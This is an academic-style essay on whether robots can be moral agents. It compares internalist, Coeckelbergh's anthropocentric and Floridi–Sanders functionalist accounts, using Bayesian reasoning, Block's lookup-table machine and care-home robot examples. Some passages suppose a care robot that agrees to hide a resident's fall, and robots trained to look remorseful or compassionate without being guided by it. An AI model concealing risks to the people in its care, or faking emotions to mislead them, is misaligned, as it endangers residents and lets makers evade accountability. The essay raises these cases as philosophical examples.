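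A robot has no such brain or history, which removes one reason for thinking that it has a mind. This doesn't show that it has none, because nobody knows which of the features people share are the ones that matter. Anyone judging a robot therefore has to rely more on its behaviour, but that behaviour may be worse evidence than a person's because of the imitation problem. If engineers train a robot on recordings of nurses, it will learn to explain and apologise as nurses do, whether or not it has anything like a nurse's reasons. Similarly, once the answers to an exam leak, even a perfect score is weak evidence that a student understands the subject. We can apply the same criteria to everyone, as Johansson recommends, and still give the same evidence different weight in different cases.

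Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weight the behaviour loses. Let S be the claim that a robot has the inner state in question, and B the claim that it behaves like a moral agent, for instance by refusing to hide a fall and giving a good reason. Then:

P(S given B) = P(B given S) × P(S) ÷ [P(B given S) × P(S) + P(B given not-S) × P(not-S)]

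P(S) is the prior, the probability of S before anyone considers the behaviour. If the prior is 0.10, an invented figure, then 100 robots out of 1,000 have the state. Suppose first that nobody designed the robots to resemble people, and that 80% of the robots with the state show the behaviour but only 4% of those without it do. Then 80 robots with the state and 36 without it show the behaviour. Of these 116 robots, 80 have the state, so the probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.69.

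If the manufacturers trained all the robots to talk like people, 90% of those with the state and 75% of those without it might behave well, which makes 90 robots and 675 robots. Only 90 of these 765 have the state, so the probability that a well-behaved robot has it rises only to about 0.12. More robots behave well than before, but their good behaviour is now very weak evidence of the state. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages. Good behaviour is 20 times likelier with the state than without it in the first case, but only 1.2 times likelier in the second.

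Long acquaintance with a robot may not make up for this, because observations of a trained robot are unlikely to be independent. Weak evidence can accumulate when it is independent. Seventeen such observations, each 1.2 times as likely if the robot has the inner state as if it doesn't, would together count for slightly more than a single observation that was 20 times as likely. But the training that taught the robot to apologise for breaking a confidence probably also taught it to comfort a frightened resident, so having seen the apology we should expect the comfort too, whether or not the robot has the inner state.

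The same rule explains why actors and swindlers do not make us doubt that people have minds. If the prior probability that a human being has a mind is 0.99, evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 raises it to about 0.992. Imitation makes behavior weaker evidence of a mind, but we were nearly certain without that evidence.

Johansson supports her proposal with two imaginary cases, a human mind transferred into a computer and aliens who are actually robots. Both are good reasons not to exclude a being because of what it is made of, but neither shows that behaviour is enough. The transferred mind came from a person, which gives us a reason besides behaviour to believe that the computer has the right inner states. If the aliens developed their moral practices without copying ours, their giving and asking for reasons is strong evidence, with a ratio closer to 20 than to 1.2. Neither of these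 reasons applies to a robot that learned to talk from human conversation.

### Block's table

In the extreme case, behaviour is no evidence at all. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could converse like an intelligent person without having any intelligence. People can type only so many words in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. A team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

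When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches its list for all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, it does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines. It can continue like this for an hour on any subject. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever thing it says. Nobody could build such a machine in practice, but if it is possible in principle, the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

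Block answers the objection that he is just inventing a stricter meaning for "intelligent" with the example of Jones, a chess player who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Once we know this, we stop regarding his play as evidence of genius, without changing what we mean by "genius". His moves reflect the grandmasters' skill, just as the machine's output reflects its programmers' intelligence. In terms of Bayes' rule, Jones is equally likely to produce brilliant moves with or without talent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that he is talented stays at the prior.

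Block's argument allows for intelligent beings that work differently from humans. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but turn out to process information very differently from us. Denying that they were intelligent would be human chauvinism. He also accepts that if engineers gave a machine general abilities to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own and not its makers'. He objects to the table because nothing in the machine works out what to say.

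Robot A is a simple version of Block's machine, and a request to keep quiet about spilt tea would expose it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that what matters about his machine is the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its inner processes. This is partly right for robot A, because more conversation would expose it. But suppose the manufacturer keeps adding entries, first for tea, then for missed medicine, then for whole conversations, until no question the resident could ask in an hour would expose the robot. The robot never begins to weigh her safety against her privacy. The people who write the entries do that weighing in advance, and the robot finds the right line. If robot A was not a moral agent with a small table, it is hard to see how a larger table could make it one.

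Block's machine is also a problem for Tollon's alternative. Each of its replies depends on everything the judge has said so far, so it would seem to learn about the judge and adapt, but it never revises its rules. An observer must therefore infer from a machine's behaviour what goes on inside it to decide whether it meets Tollon's condition of adaptability, even if moral agency is defined without mental states.

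### What an engineer could find out

Anyone who opened Block's machine and found the table would know that its conversation was an echo, without having to solve the problem of other minds. Robots don't share our make-up, but they are far more open to experiment than we are. With robot C, unlike with a nurse, engineers can record every number in the network while the robot composes its refusal. They can also copy the robot, alter one part of the copy, and see whether it still refuses.

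Evidence from the inside may also be harder to fake. If the manufacturer trained robot C only to produce the right words, nothing in its training rewarded it for having an inner organisation that looks like weighing reasons. Finding such an organisation would therefore be better evidence than another well-phrased apology, though not conclusive, since engineers can misinterpret what a set of numbers represents.

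How much this helps depends on the kind of internalism. Experiments can address the modest internalist's question, which is about causes. A strict internalist also wants to know whether the robot feels anything. This requirement is common. Semler's list of writers includes Friedman and Kahn, who claimed in 1992 that intentionality requires experiencing psychological states. Nobody has an agreed account of which physical or computational structures produce experience, so an engineer could know every number in the network and still not know what to look for. The argument from other minds does not refute strict internalism, but the strict standard may be impossible to apply to robots for a long time.

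### Which mistake is worse

A care home has to decide how to treat its robots while it is uncertain what is inside them. Behdadi and Munthe recommend precaution. If we want our ways of ascribing consciousness and moral agency to have good results, they say, we should prefer mistakenly including things that are not moral agents to mistakenly excluding things that are.

Whether that is right depends on the probabilities and on how bad each mistake would be. Including the robot is better when the probability that it is an agent, multiplied by the harm of wrongly excluding it, exceeds the probability that it is not, multiplied by the harm of wrongly including it. Assuming for simplicity that having the inner state would make the robot a moral agent, a probability of 0.69 favors inclusion if wrongful exclusion is at least about half as bad as wrongful inclusion. At 0.12, wrongful exclusion would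 have to be more than seven times as bad. The imitation problem therefore makes precaution much harder to justify.

It is also unclear why wrongful exclusion should be so bad. Precaution about consciousness makes good sense because ignoring real suffering is cruel. But if Formosa and colleagues are right that something could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, excluding such an agent would not wrong it. The harm would fall on people. The home might ignore a sound objection from the robot, or blame a nurse for the robot's decision.

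Wrongly counting machines as moral agents also causes problems, and the worst concern responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot in principle predict what it will do, and so cannot be responsible for what it does. If the machine is not responsible either, there is a "responsibility gap", in which something terrible has happened and nobody is to blame. Tollon hopes that recognising machines as moral agents will help close this gap, and *Do others mind?* accepts that a machine may one day be responsible where no human is, even if nobody can punish it.

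But suppose that robot C agrees to keep a fall secret and the resident dies. If the robot is no more an agent than a thermostat is, naming it as the responsible party only appears to close the responsibility gap. The resident's family gets no real answer, and the company has less reason to find out what went wrong in training. Several writers whom Behdadi and Munthe discuss would instead divide the responsibility among designers, users and investors, which avoids this outcome. Behdadi and Munthe object that if the machine really were a moral agent that deserved blame, people could not remove that blame by volunteering to take it.

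The objection matters only if the robot is an agent, and the probability of that is 0.12. The home also does not have to treat the robot as a moral agent in every respect at once. It can require its staff to take the robot's objections seriously and still hold the manufacturer liable for what the robot does. Taking the objections seriously would do little harm if the robot turned out to have no reasons of its own.

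## The anthropocentric account: how the robot appears to people

A care home that cannot find out what is inside its robots could stop trying. Coeckelbergh recommended something like this in 2009. He calls moral agency that people ascribe on the basis of appearance "virtual moral agency", and the responsibility that goes with it "virtual responsibility". In his view, people also ascribe agency to one another this way, so human responsibility is partly virtual too.

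Coeckelbergh wanted to explain a difference between humanoid robots and other artefacts that he thought other accounts missed. Peter-Paul Verbeek calls artefacts moral because of what they do to people, and Lorenzo Magnani because of the value that people give them. Coeckelbergh replies that nobody wants to hold a speed bump responsible for slowing the traffic, and that valuing an object is no reason to hold it responsible for anything. He argues that a humanoid robot is different because people can experience it as someone who acts.

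### The argument from everyday practice

His central argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot inspect one another's minds, so in daily life and in court they ascribe moral agency and responsibility on the basis of how others appear.
2. This practice justifies the ascriptions people make when they follow it well.
3. Whatever justifies an ascription to a human being also justifies it to anything else that appears the same in the relevant respects.
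4. A robot could appear to have the capacities that people look for in a moral agent.
5. So people would be justified in ascribing moral agency and responsibility to such a robot, to the extent that it appears to have those capacities.

The first premise draws on the problem of other minds. Coeckelbergh points out that people deal with each other without first establishing that the other has free will, and that anyone who often wondered whether his wife was a robot would risk being thought mad. Some murder trials depend on whether the accused was responsible for what he did, but even then nobody searches his mind for free will. The court reconstructs the crime and the history between the criminal and the victim, and tries to imagine how each of them saw the situation. Society still more or less accepts its conclusions.

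The second premise makes the account normative. Without it, the account would show only that people will treat some robots as moral agents, not that they may. Coeckelbergh holds that people can ascribe responsibility well or badly, because some perceptions and reconstructions are "more adequate" than others. A juror who stops listening because she dislikes the defendant's accent perceives him badly, even though nobody else in the room can see into his mind either. Coeckelbergh also gives perceivers a model for comparison, the ideal of a free, self-conscious and rational agent, to which he adds moral sensitivity and moral imagination (the ability to think of new options and to put oneself in another's place). The more closely something's conduct fits this ideal, the more responsibility people may ascribe to it.

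The argument is weakest at its first premise, because "on the basis of appearance" has two meanings. It can mean that people use appearances as evidence about one another, or that their judgements are about the appearances themselves. Suppose a driver weaves across the road, hits a cyclist and slurs his words when the police arrive. He appears drunk, and the witnesses blame him. A blood test then shows that he had a sudden attack of low blood sugar, which he had no reason to expect. The witnesses withdraw the blame, although nothing about how he appeared on the road has changed. They were judging whether he was in control of himself, and his appearance had misled them.

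Coeckelbergh could say that the blood test is one more appearance, since it doesn't reveal the driver's mind any more directly than what the witnesses saw. But if "appearance" covers whatever anyone could learn by any test, it also covers what an engineer finds on opening robot A. The fourth premise then becomes much harder to meet, because the robot would have to keep appearing to be a moral agent to people who had examined its insides.

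The third premise is doubtful too, because a nurse's human brain and upbringing give people a reason to trust her apology, and they don't have that reason when a robot apologises in the same words.

### Virtual blame, and the robots of 2009

Virtual responsibility calls for virtual blame and punishment, if it calls for any. Himma thinks that punishing someone requires being able to cause an unpleasant mental state in them. Coeckelbergh requires only the appearance of one, so a robot need only look unhappy when scolded. He thinks this avoids the problem that artefacts cannot suffer, and he expects that a robot that can look like a moral agent could also look punished.

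Coeckelbergh is not enthusiastic about virtual punishment, though. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to their crimes. Virtual punishment would let victims satisfy a wish for revenge without hurting anyone, but this is an advantage only if satisfying that wish is a worthy aim. Consequentialists justify punishment by its benefits, such as preventing crime, and Coeckelbergh sees little benefit in making robots look miserable. He suspects that it would make society less humane. He also argues that if courts can judge people only by how they appear, they should be very careful about whom they hold responsible and whether they punish at all.

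Coeckelbergh says that if we ascribe virtual responsibility to a human, a dog or a robot, we should not really punish them. This is hard to fit with the rest of his account. Prison is a real punishment, and if all human responsibility is virtual, it is unclear what could ever justify it. His comparison of social life with the theatre has the same difficulty. He says that audiences do not ask whether a good actor really has his character's feelings. That is true, but nobody in the audience at *Othello* calls the police when Othello kills his wife, because they all know that the actor has killed no one. The appearance justifies a pretended response, and only because the audience knows the facts behind it.

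Coeckelbergh judged that no machine of 2009 deserved even virtual responsibility. He distinguished virtual agency from virtual moral agency. He thought a robot might soon appear to act on a mental state, but it would not appear to have chosen freely, to apply a moral law or to use its imagination. Pets and existing robots did not appear to him to be moral agents, and he believed most people saw them the same way. Until someone built a robot that did appear to be a moral agent, he thought people should blame a robot's designers and users, who appear responsible at first sight and would have to show that they are not.

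An internalist will revise a verdict on a robot if the robot changes or if somebody learns more about it. On Coeckelbergh's account, the verdict can also change because people have grown used to talking with machines. Programs that discuss moral problems fluently are now in everyday use, so the reasons he gave for his verdict in 2009 no longer settle the matter, even if those programs are no closer to having free will.

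### Robots without emotion

In 2010 Coeckelbergh extended the argument to emotions. He considered the plan to make robots moral by giving them rules to follow. Like many philosophers and psychologists, he held that moral judgement also depends on emotion, because emotions such as compassion show people what is important in a situation. A robot that only followed rules would therefore resemble a psychopath and lack full moral agency. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015), he applied this to weapons, writing that autonomous military robots without emotions would lack "true moral capacity" and be a great moral threat.

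However, robots have no feelings, and it is unclear how anyone could establish that one did. Coeckelbergh proposed building robots that learn to appear to have emotions, and thereby to appear fully moral. He thought this was less troubling than it sounds, because human morality also relies on such appearances. For example, we rarely know what a colleague feels when she says she is sorry, but we can still get along with her.

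Emotions serve different purposes in the two halves of this argument. A psychopath is dangerous because other people's suffering does not hold him back, not because he looks cold. Some psychopaths are charming and can fake remorse well enough to fool people who know them. A rule-following robot that learned to look compassionate would therefore be as dangerous as before, and people would be slower to notice the danger.

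Coeckelbergh could answer that a robot cannot look compassionate at the right moments unless it can tell which moments call for compassion. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* argues that emotional responses should be appropriate to their context, whether or not they are authentic, and that both robots and people would have to learn what is appropriate. A robot that had learned this could tell a frightened resident from an annoyed one, which a list of rules might not let it do. But it could also detect the resident's fear, look worried and carry on with what it was doing. The danger goes away only if what the robot detects also guides what it does, which depends on its inner workings.

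### Whether a whole society could be mistaken

Torrance describes a robot gardener that shows convincing signs of distress whenever its owner treats it badly for poor mowing or weeding. Is the robot really in distress, and is the owner doing wrong? A social relationist says these questions have no correct answers beyond those that society's attitudes come to supply. Torrance, a realist, thinks a whole society could get both answers wrong. He draws a comparison with life on distant planets. Astrobiologists may disagree about what would prove that a planet has life, but how they settle the disagreement does not affect whether it has any.

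Torrance also imagines a convention of future robots debating whether human beings are conscious. Some delegates argue that there is no fact of the matter. He thinks few people listening in would accept this, since our lives revolve around what we feel.

The point also applies to moral agency. If the robots at the convention debated whether a nurse ever acts for reasons, she would think the answer depended on her, not on their vote. Torrance notes that people can mistakenly hold a machine responsible for what its designers and users should answer for, or mistakenly deny it credit it has earned. Calling these judgments mistakes implies that there is a fact they get wrong.

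Coeckelbergh has a good reply, because in 2009 he declined to take a position on such facts rather than denying that they exist. He therefore claimed less than Torrance's social relationist does, and he can say that an ascription was justified but mistaken, as when a jury convicts an innocent man on strong evidence.

The jury, however, is justified because the evidence made the man's guilt likely. If a robot's appearance justifies people in the same way, it must be evidence of something beyond itself, and it is weak evidence when manufacturers train robots to imitate people. To avoid this problem, Coeckelbergh would have to rely on his claim that appearance matters more in moral life than the truth about who has agency. The resident has a practical reason to disagree. After hearing the robot refuse to hide her fall, she may rely on it to speak up if she misses a dose of medicine. Robot A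 will do so only if somebody wrote an entry for missed medicine, however considerate it seemed about the fall.

Torrance gives appearances a smaller role. He drafts eleven conditions for judging whether an artificial agent is conscious. Some are visible in the agent's conduct, such as fluent cooperation with people and signs of needs and desires. Others concern how the agent is built, such as whether its structure matches the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain features that accompany experience in humans. He admits that the list is one person's draft and that scientists will dispute its items. A list for moral agency would need different items, but it could also combine appearances with anything else investigators can find out.

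### Hidden properties and a new anthropocentrism

Coeckelbergh's later work is mainly about moral standing, a being's claim to moral consideration. Coeckelbergh (2014) asks whether increasingly independent robots are mere machines or deserve such standing, and in *Why Care About Robots?* (2018) he calls for less certainty and more caution and patience on the question. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, criticises the "relational" approach of Coeckelbergh, David Gunkel and others, which bases moral standing on how people relate to a robot. Sætra is therefore arguing against a claim about moral patients, and his three objections do not all work equally well against a claim about agents.

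Defenders of the relational approach have presented it as a way to get beyond anthropocentrism. Sætra answers that if robots owe their standing to how humans perceive and treat them, humans are as central as ever. This objection has little force against the account of agency, which Coeckelbergh himself called anthropocentric. But Sætra also objects that the relations are one-sided, because what goes on in the robot is irrelevant to them. This is a more serious problem for agency than for standing. Unlike a patient, which may be wholly passive, an agent has to do something, and it is odd if it contributes nothing to its own agency except an impression on other people.

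Sætra also argues that the relational approach is really a properties-based approach, because how people relate to a robot depends on its properties. Whether a robot appears to be a moral agent depends on its properties too. The resident perceives the robot as a moral agent because it gives reasons, apologises and has a certain tone of voice. Coeckelbergh can accept this and still deny that these properties are the standard for agency. A joke makes people laugh because of its wording, but whether it is funny depends on people, and a Martian could not work out from a list of words which jokes are funny. Similarly, a robot's properties may make it appear to be an agent without being what agency consists in.

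Sætra next asks which properties these are. If a robot must actually have the capacities that a mutual relationship requires, he thinks that even the most sophisticated robots that imitate living things would probably fail. If it only has to be perceived as having them, he thinks the results are absurd, because people perceive human qualities in almost anything, such as the volleyball in the film *Cast Away* or a child's security blanket. This objection is weaker against Coeckelbergh's account of agency than against a relational account of standing, because people can grow fond of a volleyball but few could perceive it as a free and rational agent with a moral imagination. Even Sætra says that anything with moral duties must have at least the "semblance" of the capacities needed to consider others' claims, which is close to Coeckelbergh's requirement. But he also asks who decides which perceptions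 count, and Coeckelbergh's demanding ideal of agency does not settle that.

### Appearances made to order

Coeckelbergh says that designers can give robots whatever "mask" they want, probably a human one or that of an animal that reminds us of human infants. He describes the designer's task as creating an artificial performance, with no need for a real mind behind it. It seems to follow that a company could manufacture moral agents without giving them any moral ability.

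In 2006, Robert and Linda Sparrow raised a related worry about care robots. They argued that people who feel loved by a robot usually feel that way because they mistakenly believe it has properties it lacks, and that we have a duty to see the world as it is. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* divides the charge of deception into three claims: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions are unreal, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it is not.

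The paper replies that existing robots have no intentions, and that their designers usually just want people to communicate with them easily. It argues that even intentional deception can be acceptable, since nobody objects when film-makers set out to deceive and entertain children with a talking bear. A robot's emotions may be unreal in the sense of being artificial, but this need not matter to somebody who enjoys its company. The paper answers the charge of pretence with phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, on which there is no sharp line between reality and appearance. A robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and neither appearance obviously takes priority. Experts who tell residents that their experience is an illusion also risk being paternalistic.

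These replies are fairly persuasive about companionship, and the paper does not defend every use of a friendly robot. It agrees with the Sparrows that there is a moral problem when a home uses robots to reduce human contact. It also says that designers who want people to trust their robots should, for now, avoid building ones that people will find deceptive.

The replies are much less persuasive about responsibility, because nobody expects the talking bear to answer for anything. Suppose the maker of robot A learns that residents blame the company for the robot's mistakes. It adds some pauses, a worried tone and a longer apology, and residents come to see the robot as someone who tried hard and failed. Under Coeckelbergh's 2009 rule, people should blame designers and users until a robot appears to be a moral agent, so the company would have come closer to escaping blame by changing how the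 robot speaks.

Coeckelbergh's account allows robots and humans to share responsibility, so the company might still keep most of it. But he wants people to ask whether, and how much, the robot *appears* to share its responsibility with others, and the company can influence that appearance too. This is the account's worst problem as a guide to responsibility, because it lets a company alter the standard people judge it by.

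### Which perceptions are "more adequate"?

People do not all see the same robot in the same way. Coeckelbergh expects people who grow up with personal robots to experience them differently from elderly people who first meet them late in life. He reports that people in nursing homes already respond differently to the same robot, and that attitudes towards living with robots in Japan differ from those in Europe or the United States. His paper is about how robots could contribute to good human lives, and knowing about these differences is useful for that purpose. For example, a robot seal may comfort one resident and depress her neighbour, in which case the home can give it to the first.

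The care home cannot leave the question of the robot's moral agency to each resident's perception. If one resident sees the robot as a colleague of the nurses and her neighbour sees it as an appliance, each may be justified in how she talks to it. But if someone dies after the robot kept a fall secret, the people investigating the death need a single answer about who was responsible. Coeckelbergh's account can supply one only if some perceptions of the robot are more adequate than others, and he has to explain what makes them so without appealing to what is inside the robot.

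If he defined the more adequate perception as the one that society accepts, society could never be wrong about who is responsible. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the muscles of the face, so a defendant who has it may look indifferent to what he did. Even if everyone in court sees a man without remorse, their agreement does not make their perception adequate. Appealing to good consequences does not help either, because blaming an innocent person may sometimes be useful without making anyone's perception of him more adequate.

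A more promising answer is that a perception is more adequate when the perceiver is more careful. This fits Coeckelbergh's suggestion that we should ascribe agency on the model of art, not science. A critic who has read a novel twice will usually interpret it better than one who skimmed it, and she doesn't need to know what the author privately thought. Similarly, someone who has watched robot A give a speech about hidden injuries after a resident spilt her tea perceives the robot better than someone who has heard only the refusal.

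The natural explanation for why seeing more of the robot makes a perception better, and not merely different, is that it helps the observer find out how the robot works. If so, the observer has no reason to stop before reading the engineer's report. A phenomenologist can say that the report only presents the robot as it appears in a laboratory, but the engineer's view can still explain the resident's, and not the other way round. An engineer who knows about the table can explain why the robot seemed considerate after the fall, and can predict that it will talk nonsense about the tea. A resident who thinks the robot is considerate will wrongly expect it to ignore the tea.

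The doctor's report on the defendant improves on the jury's first impression in the same way, because it explains why he looked indifferent. So it seems that Coeckelbergh cannot use "more adequate" as he needs to without some facts about what produces an appearance. These facts need not include consciousness, since the engineer can correct the resident without knowing whether the robot feels anything. This part of the argument therefore supports only a modest internalism.

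### The verdict on the three robots

Coeckelbergh's account treats robots A, B and C alike after the single refusal, because they appear the same to the resident. Each robot shows some moral sensitivity by mentioning the danger of a fall and telling only the nurse, but one short speech hardly makes it appear free or imaginative. The resident may therefore ascribe only a little moral agency to each robot, since ascriptions should be in proportion to apparent features. If the robot later announced her fall in the dining room, she could reproach it for breaking its word, but the only punishment the account allows would be for it to look ashamed.

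Over the following weeks the verdicts may diverge. Robot A's limits will show as soon as something happens that its table does not cover. Robot B weighs safety against privacy sensibly, but may seem mechanical when a resident wants to talk about loyalty or grief. Robot C, if its makers trained it on human conversation, will probably have something fitting to say about all of these, whatever goes on inside it. Robot A would too if the manufacturer made its table large enough. The resident could then be justified in ascribing more moral agency to robot A, which looks up its answers, than to robot B, which weighs her safety against her privacy.

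## The functionalist account: observable behaviour at a chosen level of description

Neither the resident's impression of robot A nor any beliefs the robot had would matter to Floridi and Sanders. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* they call their position "mind-less morality". The label "functionalist" can mislead here, because functionalism about the mind defines a belief or a pain by its causes and effects, while Floridi and Sanders leave beliefs and pains out of their account.

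### Levels of abstraction

Their main tool is the level of abstraction, an idea from computer science. Floridi's later chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, which restates the argument, introduces the idea with an overheard conversation about an unnamed object. Anne, a possible buyer, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says the engine isn't the original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says it keeps its value but the spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car. Each describes different features of it, and all three could be right.

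An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values, plus a statement of the feature it stands for, such as an object's number of previous owners. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The choice of level determines which facts the description includes, so on this view the question "Is this an agent?" has no answer until somebody states the level.

At any level, a thing's state is the set of values its observables have at a given moment, and its transition rules are the rules by which it moves from one state to the next. It is an agent at that level if it meets three conditions there:

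1. Interactivity: it and its environment can act on each other.
2. Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus from outside.
3. Adaptability: its interactions can change its transition rules.

Philosophers usually mean something much stronger by "autonomy", so Behdadi and Munthe rename the second condition "independence". Whether a thing meets the conditions depends on what the level of description includes. A rock does not interact with anything in thirty seconds of video, but it would count as interactive in a record long enough to show erosion.

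### Matchboxes that learn

Floridi's most useful example is Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie built it from matchboxes in the early days of machine learning. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator picks each move by taking a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a defeat, the operator removes the beads that Menace played. After a draw, the operator replaces each bead played with two of the same colour, and after a win, with four.

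Suppose a box contains two green, two red and two blue beads, and Menace plays green. The chance of green was one in three. The next time this position comes up, the chance is one in five if Menace lost the game, three in seven if it drew and five in nine if it won. After enough games, Menace never loses.

Floridi describes Menace at three levels. At the first, an observer watches a single game and sees the board and the result. Menace responds to its opponent, and its choices are not fixed by what the opponent does, so it is interactive and autonomous. But no learning can be observed in one game, so at this level Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent. At the second, an observer watches a whole tournament and can tell from the results that how Menace chooses moves is changing. Menace then meets all three conditions and is an agent.

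The third observer can also look inside the boxes, and sees that Menace always follows the same rule, which is to draw a bead from the right box and then adjust the beads after the game. Only the number of beads changes, and that is part of Menace's state. Since its rules never change, Menace is not adaptive at this level of description, and so is not an agent.

### Good and evil as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders count any such agent as a moral agent if it can do good or evil. Floridi imagines two agents in a hospital, H and W. Both record how patients are doing, make flexible decisions, and revise their procedures based on their successes and failures. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is a human being and the other is a machine. Floridi argues that if we cannot tell which is which from the security video, we should accept both as moral agents.

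Whether a moral agent is good or evil depends on a threshold. A threshold function *f* takes the values of the observables and returns a number, and people agree on a tolerance *T*. The agent is morally good if, at all times,

*f*(o₁, …, oₙ) ≤ *T*

and evil if any of its actions breaks the limit. For an email filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, it could be the distance between their actual well-being and the well-being they ought to have.

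A care home could score its robots by adding ten points each time they hide a resident's fall and one each time they reveal a secret needlessly, with a tolerance of five points a month. A robot that reveals four harmless secrets then counts as good, and one that hides a single fall counts as evil. The calculation is exact, but people make the moral judgement when they choose the points and the tolerance. Floridi accepts that setting the tolerance takes human ethical judgement. The threshold is therefore a reasonable measure of moral performance, but it does not measure moral competence, because a robot can stay under five points without understanding why a fall matters more than a secret.

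### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to scold an app, but he separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something morally good or bad if it is the source. To be responsible, and so deserve praise or blame, it must also have the right intentional states. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying not to, so in Floridi's view he is accountable for both acts but not responsible for them. A search-and-rescue dog is the source of a good act even though it treats finding people as a game.

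Since blame is out of place, Floridi suggests modifying a harmful program, disconnecting it, or deleting it without a backup. He compares this to raising a river's banks after a flood, which nobody regards as punishing the river. Behdadi and Munthe see an advantage in the separation because it lets people treat a program's bad conduct as more than a misfortune or a technical error. If a robot hid a resident's fall, a care home could withdraw it before anyone had worked out whether the developer or the manager was to blame.

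Oedipus and the dog both have minds, so the examples give mind-less morality weaker support than they seem to. Oedipus meant to kill the man he met on the road but did not know who the man was. His case shows that someone can do a terrible thing without deserving blame for it, but not that something with no intentions can do wrong. Floridi also hopes that recognising artificial sources of evil will let us stop looking for a responsible individual. This doesn't follow from separating wrongdoing from blame either, since a robot could be the source of the harm while its manufacturer deserved all the blame.

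Floridi and Sanders do not need to know why H killed the patient, which an internalist would ask, or how H appeared to the people on the ward, which a defender of the anthropocentric account would ask. People choose the level of description, but once they have chosen it, their experience of the machine makes no difference to whether it meets the conditions. Menace's results, for example, improve over a tournament even if its opponents find it dull.

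### Who chooses the level?

If agency depends on the level of description, choosing the level may decide in advance whether a system counts as an agent. According to *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a critical chapter on the theory, Floridi and Sanders treat a moral agent as essentially a system viewed through a particular level. H and W seem alike because the video leaves out whatever might distinguish them. Similarly, a red apple and a green one can look alike in a black-and-white photograph, but we don't conclude that they are the same colour.

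Floridi replies that "anything goes" does not follow, because people can compare levels by how informative they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. He also places two constraints on a level for judging agency: human beings must qualify as agents at that level, and earthquakes must not. These constraints are sensible but do not single out his level. A level that included an agent's reasons would also meet them, and Menace would not qualify as an agent there. Explanatory power also favours the level at which Menace is not an agent, because someone who can count the beads can explain why its play improves and calculate the odds of its next move, which nobody could do from the tournament results alone.

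Floridi's other defence is that users of commercial software usually cannot read its code, so a level of description that leaves out the code is appropriate for them. That may well be the right level for deciding how to use the software. But it is an odd basis for moral agency, because a robot would stop being an agent for anyone who read its code, and a company that wanted its robot to be accountable would have a reason to keep the code secret.

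The same reasoning casts doubt on human agency. If experience changes the connections in a brain according to fixed laws, someone who could observe every connection would find unchanging rules and a changing state, just as with the beads. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, concedes that at a low enough level of description we could not ascribe agency even to ourselves. Either people would stop being agents once someone knew enough neuroscience, or something can still be an agent when we know how it works.

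The second option is much more plausible, and Hooker (2018) develops it in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. He defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by mechanisms and by the agent's reasons. His example is a household robot that has not done the dishes. When its owner asks why, the robot says that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic told it to avoid water until he could apply a coating. Hooker thinks the owner could know the robot's program thoroughly and still rationally regard it as an agent, provided that such exchanges routinely make sense. What the owner found in the code would then count against the robot's agency only if it undermined the explanation by reasons, for example by showing that the robot gives the same speech about rust whenever anyone asks it to do anything.

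### Rivers, paint and carers

Floridi and Sanders's conditions also cover things that few people would call moral agents. Floridi counts companies, email filters and SmartPaint as agents at suitable levels of description. SmartPaint is a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it. It can contribute to a disaster by failing to reveal a crack in a bridge, so it seems to be a moral agent by his definition.

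Floridi accepts this drawback, and he adds that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to the kitchen wall, are not agents at any level. But the conditions are easy to meet if the level leaves enough out. Suppose a river is described at a level that includes the rain in its valley and the height of the water, but not the snow melting upstream or the shape of the riverbed. At that level, the river is interactive because it and its banks act on each other, autonomous because it sometimes rises when no rain has fallen, and adaptive because each flood cuts the bed deeper, so that the same rainfall later produces a different rise. If it drowns a village, it has caused evil. Floridi could rightly reply that a better level would include the snow and the riverbed, but the same objection applies to Menace, because a better level for it would include the beads.

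Sullins, who builds on Floridi and Sanders, has a better way to exclude the river. He asks three questions about a robot, each from a "reasonable level of abstraction":

1. Is it significantly autonomous, in the engineer's sense that no other agent or user directly controls it?
2. Is its behaviour so complex that we can make sense of it only by ascribing an intention to do good or harm?
3. Can we make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent?

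If the answer to all three is yes, the robot is a moral agent. A remotely operated robot fails the first test. The river fails the second, because snow and gravity explain the flood without any appeal to malice. A robot carer would pass the third if we could understand its behaviour only by ascribing to it the belief that it had a duty to its patients. Sullins says this belief can be "merely apparent" and the robot need not be conscious. He thought no machine available in 2006 met this standard, although he also described some of the modest robots of the time as moral agents "of a sort".

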